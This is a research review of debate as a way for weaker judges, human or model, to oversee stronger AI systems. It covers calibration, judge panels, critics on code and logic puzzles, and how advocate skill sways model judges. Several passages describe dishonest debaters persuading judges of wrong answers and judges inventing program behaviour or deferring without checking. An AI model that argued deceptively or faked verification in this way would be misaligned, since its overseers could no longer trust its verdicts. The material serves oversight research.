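A judge's confidence after a debate is some indication of whether the judge is right. Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts from people who judged a debate alone and people who would later discuss it in a group. Overall, 61.3% of these verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75%, and just 27.6% of the verdicts met it. An overseer could use confidence to set doubtful cases aside, but would have to set aside most cases and would still get one in four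 of the rest wrong.

Confidence was a much less useful guide to accuracy after consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, than after debate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 with consultancy, although accuracy did not improve. With debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy improved too.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern in the COVID-19 study. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, further above what they would have scored by always answering 50%. Judges in both formats were overconfident, especially when they reported probabilities above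 80%.

If debate corrects a general belief, the correction should carry over to other questions on the topic. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people who read a debate on one question and then answered a different one. A judge who had read about the American ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they answered beforehand.

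That was not significantly better than chance. The final accuracy almost equals the 57.6% accuracy of judges who answered the question under debate, which the researchers read as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so whether corrections carry over remains unknown.

### Giving a model a belief

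Both research groups also used language models as judges, most of them much weaker than today's best models. A model has no upbringing or political loyalties, so the researchers had to give it a starting belief.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the profiles of their human participants, including age, education, politics, religion and answers to the COVID-19 survey. After debates, GPT-4o with these personas was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters also saw the profile and 77.3% if they did not. People were right 70.1% of the time. Without a persona, GPT-4o scored 69.8% and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 70.7%.

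The personas clearly did not make GPT-4o judge like the people it was imitating. It gave the same verdict as the matching person in only 66% of debates. Two judges with accuracies of 78% and 70% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Without a persona, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more often (68%). The higher accuracy is a result about prompting, but it is little evidence of how a sceptical person would judge. GPT-4o may also have known about much of the COVID-19 research from its training, and the debaters were copies of the same model.

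Carro and colleagues first tested models without an added belief, then instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after debate, averaged over both orders in which a judge could read the arguments.

| Judge | No added belief | True belief added | False belief added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
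| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 63% | 81% → 70% | 25% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% → 59% | 82% → 74% | 45% → 14% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% → 48% | 77% → 62% | 11% → 18% |

Without an added belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). None of the three small open models at the bottom of the table improved, and Gemma got much worse, a statistically significant drop.

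When judges were given a belief, debate often strengthened it. GPT-5.2 became almost perfectly accurate when the belief was true and abandoned most of its few correct answers when it was false. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted in the same directions, but not significantly when it answered the question under debate. Its shifts were larger when it answered a related question, and significant before correction. Qwen ended at 14% accuracy when given a false belief. Llama and Gemma moved against the belief they were given, losing accuracy when it was true and gaining some when it was false. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with either belief. They were the only models with significant gains, of seven and ten points, when the researchers averaged the true-belief and false-belief results.

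Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it started with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with a false one, as if it gave some weight to whatever the adviser said. These shifts largely cancelled out. For this judge, Carro and colleagues compared debate and consultancy directly and found no significant difference in final accuracy, with or without an added belief.

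The small models did poorly in large part because they favoured whichever argument came first. With no added belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant preference. Averaging the two orders makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make a judge that often decides by position more accurate.

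Telling a model to hold a view may not give it anything like a human belief. The prompt told each model to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, so a model that kept the false answer may have been obeying the first part of the prompt. One that switched to the true answer may have already known it, since models without an added belief answered about 80% of the questions correctly before any debate. In the panel experiments, Claude Sonnet 4's confidence also depended more on its instructions than on whether its answer was correct. When given a false belief, it was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

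The same prior knowledge complicates the paper's main contrast, that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker models do not. Carro and colleagues report no test of that difference. People started at 41% and had plenty of room to improve, while most of the larger models started above 84%. The debaters probably had only a small lead over those models, too, so they may have had little to teach the models. The study does show that a developer can't assume a model judge will benefit from debate because people did.

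### Adding more judges

A panel might cancel out one judge's prejudices if its members have different ones. Carro and colleagues tested this by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The members judged separately, and the researchers combined their verdicts afterwards, first by simple majority and then by giving more weight to more confident judges.

Simple majorities were right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. The accuracy of confidence-weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final figure of any human condition. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028).

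These gains come mostly from the debate rather than the voting, because the researchers applied the same voting rule before and after the debate. Individual judges in the pooled sample were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Taking a simple majority added about one percentage point, and weighting the votes added another three, or two groups out of 72. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, a majority of three would have been right about 67% of the time, but the sample is too small to tell whether the groups really did worse than that.

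Talking did not help people either. In one condition, two to four judges discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy had risen from 52% to 63% after reading the debate, though this gain was not statistically significant after correction. After the discussion, their accuracy was 62%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person chatted with two language models, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance.

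The model panels had three or seven members, each given either a true or a false belief. One belief always had a majority of one, and each belief had the majority in half the panels. The majority belief largely determined the results. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted after a debate, they were right 95% of the time if most held the true belief and 12% of the time if most held the false one. Their average of 54% therefore reflects the researchers' mix of panels, and a panel of models not given beliefs could do much better or worse.

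Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44% during the discussion (p = 0.022), significantly below every other three-judge method for the same model. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1% of cases. But there was also clear pressure to conform. When consensus was required, 54% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Without that requirement, the figures were 25% and 8%.

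In panels of three copies of the same model without forced consensus, minority judges gave way to the majority in 26% of cases when their belief was true and 18% when it was false. The difference was not significant, so it doesn't establish that falsehoods spread more easily. But minority judges were not detectably better at holding on to true beliefs than false ones, which suggests that discussion among identical models is a poor way to find out which of them is right.

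Discussion improved accuracy only in diverse panels of seven, from 58% to 64% (p = 0.006). Carro and colleagues built the diverse panels from five different models and gave each judge a demographic profile. In panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges, accuracy fell from 51% to 48% during discussion. The researchers tested the difference between these two changes directly and found it significant (p < 0.001). Panels of three showed the same pattern, but it could have been due to chance.

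Even the successful panels gained less than six points overall. They had been at 61% before the debate, so about half of the gain only made up for what they had lost while reading it. The researchers also changed the models and the profiles at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which mattered. They did not test voting in diverse panels, which is perhaps the most obvious next experiment.

Panels of seven judges did not do significantly better than panels of three under any of the methods. The largest difference was in confidence-weighted voting, where seven judges reached 62% and three reached 55%, but it was not significant after correction. The larger panels had also been ahead before the debate began.

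### Why extra judges add so little

Voting removes many random errors but does not remove a systematic error that all the judges share. In most real panels the judges share some of their errors, and the correlation between their errors measures how much.

Suppose each of k judges is wrong with probability ε. If their errors are independent, the share of judges who are wrong on a question has a variance of ε(1 − ε)/k, which shrinks steadily as the panel grows. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of φ, the variance is larger:

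variance = [ε(1 − ε)/k] × [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, use this formula to explain why their juries of small models gained so little. As φ approaches 1, the second bracket approaches k and cancels the division by k, so the panel varies as much as a single judge. The formula can also be turned round to ask how many independent judges would have the same variance as the real panel:

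effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

| Judges on the panel | Effective votes if φ = 0 | If φ = 0.1 | If φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2.6 |

The last column uses the average correlation that Kohli (2026) measured among nine models from seven developers in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, they were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. Going from three judges to seven adds less than half an independent vote. Carro and colleagues did not measure error correlations, but copies of one model probably share at least as many mistakes as models from different companies, which would help explain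 why their larger panels gained nothing.

Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member on 71.8%. If the judges had made the same number of mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 points on one and 2.5 on the other. However, an overseer often won't have the answer key needed to identify the best member.

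Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looked. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If equally accurate judges had made their errors independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different developers 0.39. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly reduced the panel's effective votes, to 1.9. Kohli also gave more weight to the more accurate judges, using the answer key to set the weights, but gained only 0.2 points over a simple majority on the main set of questions. Confidence-weighted voting, the best method for people in the study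 by Carro and colleagues, has the same problem if judges are confidently wrong about the same things.

Laddha and colleagues found much the same among smaller models. They tested how well 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, could tell whether a student model's answer was correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of the ten possible three-judge juries drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. Letting the judges criticise one another's verdicts and revise their own lowered accuracy in every arrangement they tried. A mixed panel that discussed its verdicts was 3.3 points less accurate than its strongest member, apparently because confident wrong verdicts spread to judges that had been right.

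Neither jury study involved debaters, and the judges in the second could compare each answer with the correct one, which a debate judge can't do. A debater could in principle lower the correlation by pointing out a mistake that all the judges would otherwise make. A misleading argument could also raise it, since every judge on the panel reads the same argument.

People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions are worth between four and six independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 human annotators. On subjects where most people share a false belief, members of a human panel would make the same mistakes as each other, as the models do.

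## Model judges who can see the whole problem

When judges can see the whole problem, the debaters' advantage over them is in skill rather than information. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* calls this a reasoning gap. Most of the evidence about it comes from experiments with language models as judges.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2024. They turned nine existing question sets into choices between two answers and sampled 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could read: yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, a version of the very hard science test GPQA in which only the debaters had an expert's explanation, and QuALITY. In five others, the judge saw everything: exam questions, grade-school mathematics with solutions written as code, formal logic, questions that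 invite popular misconceptions, and GPQA without the explanation. The ninth combined college-level questions with images.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Developers have long since replaced all four models.

Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all nine tasks. But the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, and debate did much less well when compared with judges who had no help.

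| Judge | Debate against no help, hidden text | Debate against no help, visible text problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Only Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions, and debate made no significant difference there (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues think GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges for problems the judges could see in full, since Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. With those two judges, debate helped slightly or not at all. The one positive result is weak evidence because the researchers made several such comparisons. Even on the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it read the article directly.

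The researchers also read 24 debates that Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. Often the honest debater had already pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use it. The other 12 came from the questions about misconceptions. Half of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had picked the reading that suited its answer.

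Kenton and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is that models are trained to answer questions directly, not to judge debates, so some training as a judge might help. Asking the judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy. The researchers guess that weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

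### When the model picks its own side

Kenton and colleagues also looked at what happens when the model argues for the answer it would have chosen. They reused the existing sessions in which the assigned answer happened to match the model's own choice. That choice was correct on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the visible-text problems and 71% of the image questions.

Judges with a single adviser were about as convinced when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. This is close to deference, which gives high accuracy when the adviser is usually right. On the hidden-text tasks, this setup, called consultancy, produced higher accuracy than debate.

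With debate, the judges followed the model's choice less often. This made them slightly less accurate when the model was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. The second effect matters more if a developer uses the verdicts as a training signal, because approving a model's mistakes trains it to repeat them.

### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Two years later, in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported initial results from the next test with judges who could see the whole problem. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. Judges who saw the answers without any arguments did at least as well as judges in either debate or consultancy. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever answer sounded plausible.

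Some of that failure came from the answer key. On one coding benchmark, the judge accepted 90% of wrong answers after debate and 30% when it saw only the answer. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. In one, the instructions specified a series covering a range of dates with both ends included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's approval of them was scored as a mistake.

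For the May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with more reliable answer keys. The code problems were 976 competitive programming exercises from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. The logic problems were the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows several coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

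One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer, and a second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Both made two rounds of speeches before a weaker model gave its verdict. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. This baseline avoids the handicap in most earlier studies, where a model could have to argue for an answer it would not have chosen.

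| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy, macro-F1 points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
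| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate. The two null results are fairly informative because the study would probably have detected a benefit of more than three to five points.

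Macro-F1 averages an F1 score for right answers and one for wrong answers. For wrong answers, a "hit" is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, and the score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + wrong answers accepted + right answers rejected)

The score for right answers uses the same formula, with right answers accepted as the hits. The published rates for the Gemini pairing imply these counts:

| 120 logic puzzles, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Consultancy | Debate |
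|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 74 | 75 |
| Right answers rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 23 | 35 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 22 | 10 |
| F1 on right answers | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| F1 on wrong answers | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the judge rejecting 12 more wrong answers. The other two successful pairings show a similar pattern. Accepted wrong answers fell from 27.7% to 18.5% of all verdicts with the Opus judge and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the Qwen judge, while rejected right answers barely changed.

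The Gemini judge could solve only one puzzle in eight, but after a debate it correctly evaluated 92% of the answers. It could do this because testing a proposed rule against the example grids is much easier than discovering the rule.

### The critic has to know more than the judge

Researchers often argue that models can supervise one another because checking an answer is easier than producing it. Checking was easier in every pairing here. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but could tell whether an answer was right 76% to 91% of the time. Since this was equally true of the pairings in which debate had no effect, it can't explain why debate's effect differed between pairings.

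The difference did track how well the critic classified answers compared with a judge who saw only the problem and the answer. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better. In the gpt-oss pairing it was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge could gain much from its critic.

Elasky and colleagues then swapped the judge in the larger Qwen pairing for the 122B model, the same one that played the critic, and had it judge the same code debates again. They also tried both judges with the simpler prompt. These are the macro-F1 scores:

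| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

A better judge scored much higher without a critic, but the score after a debate stayed near 0.84 for every version of the judge the researchers tried. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, and to a non-significant 1.9 with the simpler prompt.

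That ceiling is probably the critic's own performance. In all three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's macro-F1, so a developer who trusted the critic could have skipped the judge and used the critic's assessment directly. A judge is useful because the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment did not test that. The critic was free to give its own assessment, and the instructions for the code problems described the exercise as a collaborative review that both sides could win. The results show that a weaker judge can use a sincere expert's criticism, but they provide much less evidence about how a judge would handle a skilled liar, which is the case adversarial debate is meant for.

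### Checking a claim or taking it as testimony

A critic's superior knowledge doesn't help if the judge ignores or merely repeats it. Elasky and colleagues therefore had a Claude Opus model review a sample of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any of its own work, such as tracing the program or testing the rule on an example.

| Judge | Consultancy | Answer only | Full debate | Answer and critic's opening |
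|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 61% | 53% | 25% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked less when a critic took part. gpt-oss-20B was evidently able to check, since it did so in 82% of the consultancies reviewed, but it did so in only 31% of the debates. In most debates, it weighed the critic's statement against the proposer's instead of checking. The exact rates are uncertain because no person verified the reviewer's labels, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a drop this large.

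A programming exercise about trees shows what useful checking looks like. The program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root, so that the root's subtree has n nodes and the other n − 1 subtrees have 1 each. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n.

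Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge reran the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case, produced a table of ticks and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge recalculated the minimum itself, then tried n = 3 and s = 3, a case neither debater had run. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, so the program should have rejected this input, but it didn't. The judge changed its verdict and rightly rejected the program.

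The gpt-oss judge faced an equally simple objection in an exercise about the smallest number of points to block on a grid. When n = 0, the right answer is 1, because only the origin needs blocking. The critic correctly said the program got this case wrong, but claimed it printed 0 when it printed 4. The judge drew up a table stating that the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1, though the program had no such rule. The judge dismissed the critic with 99% confidence, when tracing four lines of code by hand would have shown that the critic was right about the error.

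That table shows that a judge can appear to check the work without being accurate, and a judge who tries hard to find faults can invent them. The original prompt told judges to be suspicious of the proposer's defence and to trace the code independently. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said a program worked, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them, citing a bug that the preceding line of code made impossible. This may be why the simpler prompt raised that judge's scores in consultancy. But simplifying the prompt does not help every judge. It lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because that model more often gave its verdicts in an unreadable format.

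In 89% to 100% of the cases where judges accepted a wrong grid on the logic puzzles, they had adopted the proposer's rule and confirmed that the grid followed it, without testing whether the rule was right. A critic helps by giving the judge another rule to compare with the proposer's.

Five pairings can't establish which of the two conditions matters. In the pairings that failed, the critic knew no more than the judge and the judge stopped checking, and no pairing had only one of these problems. The rerun with the larger judge is slight evidence that the critic's advantage matters, since removing most of it removed most of the gain, but Elasky and colleagues did not publish checking rates for that judge. A cleaner test would pair a much better critic with a judge that rarely checks, or train such a judge to check while keeping the same critic.

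### One critique was enough

The judges needed only the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, verdicts with and without the later speeches agreed 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. With Qwen3-4B as judge, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but they did not make the judge more accurate.

Adding more one-sided argument doesn't have the same effect as adding a critic. On the code problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own answer. This made no significant difference with the larger Qwen pairing (+2.1 points, p = 0.24) and made the smaller one do worse (−5.6 points, p = 0.003).

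In theory, the later exchanges narrow a large dispute to a point the judge can check. In these tasks, the critic could often name that point immediately, as a single failing input or a cell in a grid. Rebuttals might matter more for long arguments with no such shortcut, or for debaters trained to use them, but this study included neither.

### How large a gap can debate bridge?

Together, the results might suggest that debate helps most when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the weakest judge and the judge equal to the debaters both did worse with debate on problems they could see in full, and only a judge in between did significantly better. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit for their smallest judge and little for a judge as strong as the critic.

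*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds some support at the weak end of judge ability. It compares debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better with the collaborative procedure, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% better with debate. The proposed explanation is that weak judges find it easier to verify a consensus than to decide between sophisticated opponents. With a second pair of advisers, the results did not vary significantly with judge ability, so the evidence for this pattern comes from only one pair.

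But the pairings studied by Elasky and colleagues don't fit the idea of an ideal gap if the gap means a difference in solving problems. The Qwen judge trailed its debaters by 8.5 points at solving problems and gained 14 points. The gpt-oss judge trailed by 8.7 points and gained nothing. The Gemini judge trailed by 50 points and gained as much as the Qwen judge. The gains depended on the difference in recognising a right answer, which can be small when the difference in solving is large, or the reverse.

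In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plain-language account of the May study, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write that debate helped judges above a threshold of capability. On the code problems, the Qwen model that benefited from debate was the best solver of the three judges. But with the original prompt, gpt-oss-20B judged bare answers better than the Qwen model did (0.79 against 0.66), so a threshold of general judging ability doesn't explain the split either.

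Engels and colleagues tested general capability more systematically. They had 13 models judge and debate 20 questions from each of four sets, two of which involved a text hidden from the judge. They measured general capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Models with higher ratings were better judges on three of the four sets, but debaters' success at misleading the judge hardly depended on their general capability.

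Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could withstand very persuasive debaters. But both debaters in each match were the same model, so any extra skill helped the honest side as well as the dishonest one. The flat line shows that those gains roughly cancelled out, not that a judge could resist a dishonest debater who was better than the honest one.

They also estimated how well debate would work in a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain succeeds only if every link does. For a total gap of 400 rating points and the best chain length, debate had an estimated 51.7% chance of success. Three other oversight games, such as finding a hidden fault in a program, had estimated chances between 9.4% and 13.5%.

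Debate leads in that comparison mostly because of the scoring. A judge who flips a coin between two answers is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. At 51.7%, then, the judge has almost no useful influence on the outcome. The estimate is also an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart. Still, it is consistent with the other studies, in which the judge's accuracy in debate falls toward chance as the gap grows.

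Judges of intermediate ability may benefit most from debate, but that does not make their verdicts the most accurate. A strong judge gains little because it already does well without debate, and it is still the better choice when one is available. When the system being judged is more capable than every available judge, that option does not exist. The judge must then be able to check the particular objection a critic raises, and general ratings of ability predict this poorly.

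### What model judges can stand in for

Model judges make it possible to run experiments that would be impractical with people. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models. Elasky and colleagues estimate that their 976 full debates on code cost about $58, excluding the initial answers. Khan and colleagues paid a human judge more than that for two hours of work. The closest experiment with people, the pilots described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, ended after 20 debates.

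Developers already use models to grade other models' work. The model is the actual judge there rather than a stand-in, so the May study is direct evidence about how to get better grades from it. Elasky and colleagues recommend first testing a small sample with known answers to see whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Training on better grades doesn't guarantee a better model.

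Model judges are much less reliable as substitutes for people. People and GPT-4-Turbo gained about the same from debate on hidden texts, but in the study by Carro and colleagues, people with no text hidden from them improved while most of the models did not. The reasons for failure may also differ. gpt-oss-20B could trace a short program but didn't, whereas a person who has never programmed may want to check and not know how. Kenton and colleagues consider it a key uncertainty whether people could follow the arguments of superhuman systems at all, and experiments in which weak models judge slightly stronger ones can't resolve it.

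The tasks are also easier to judge than the ones for which people most need help. A judge can work through an input on which a program fails, but a research plan may rest on a weak assumption that no quick test exposes. Even mathematics was difficult in early trials, because models often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense. A critic who exposed the bad reasoning would have pushed the judge towards rejecting a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues have since reported gains in mathematics for the same three pairings, but it is still unclear whether critics can turn less well-defined work into claims that a judge can check.

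## Tests of how far an advocate's skill moves a model judge

Debate experiments usually pit a model against a copy of itself, so neither side has the better advocate. In practice, one side may argue better, and the verdict could then depend on the advocates' skill instead of on who is right. Researchers test for this by changing who argues the same case or how an advocate presents the same argument.

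### Content and delivery

A debate can make a judge more accurate only if it can change the judge's mind. But the judge should respond to an argument's content, such as decisive evidence or a flaw in the other side's reasoning, rather than its delivery, such as confident wording, padding or speaking order.

Models have trouble resisting misinformation while still accepting valid corrections. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measured both abilities and found a trade-off between them. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) argues that models need training in both, since they will encounter a mix of good and bad persuasion. Advocates can also seem persuasive without arguing logically. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), language models ranked high for how persuasive they seemed but much lower for their logic.

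Suppose four judges are each right 60% of the time when both sides argue plainly. A better argument for the correct side raises a judge's accuracy by 20 percentage points if the judge responds to content. If a judge responds to delivery, polish raises the chance of winning by 15 points for whichever side has it.

| What moves the judge | Both sides plain | Correct side adds a better argument | Correct side adds polish | Wrong side adds polish |
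|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Delivery only | 60% | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Both | 60% | 80% | 75% | 45% |
| Neither | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Matching strong advocates against weak ones would identify only the judge that responds to neither arguments nor delivery. Strong advocates tend to have better arguments and better delivery, so they would win more often before any of the other three kinds of judge. To tell those three apart, an experimenter needs questions with known answers and has to vary content and delivery separately.

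### Fifteen appeals that divided the court

The largest test of strong advocates against weak ones uses real legal disputes. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, extend their conference paper *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*. They took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They treat a dissent as a sign that competent experts can disagree about the answer.

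GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote several arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. A judge then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. The 20 judges included several models at two reasoning settings. They all read the same prompts and gave about 24,000 verdicts in total.

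The advocates appeared on either side at random, so each should win about half the time before a judge who ignores their skill. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as the distance from that even split:

persuadability = |wins by one advocate − wins by the other| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate in a pair wins 75% of the trials, the pair's score is 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5. A judge's overall score combines all six pairs of advocates. The formula ignores which advocate is ahead, so luck alone pushes the score a little above zero. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that decided by coin flip would score roughly 0.04 on average.

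Every judge favoured the stronger advocates by a statistically significant margin. On average, stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

### Two reasons for a low score

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest overall score of all 20 judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored low. A judge can score low because it forms its own view of the case or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

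Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to find out which explanation applied. In one, they repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. In the other, the judge decided the case from the facts alone, then saw it again with a single argument for the side it had rejected.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, average | Stronger advocate wins, most lopsided pair | Verdict changes in reverse order | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument |
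|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |

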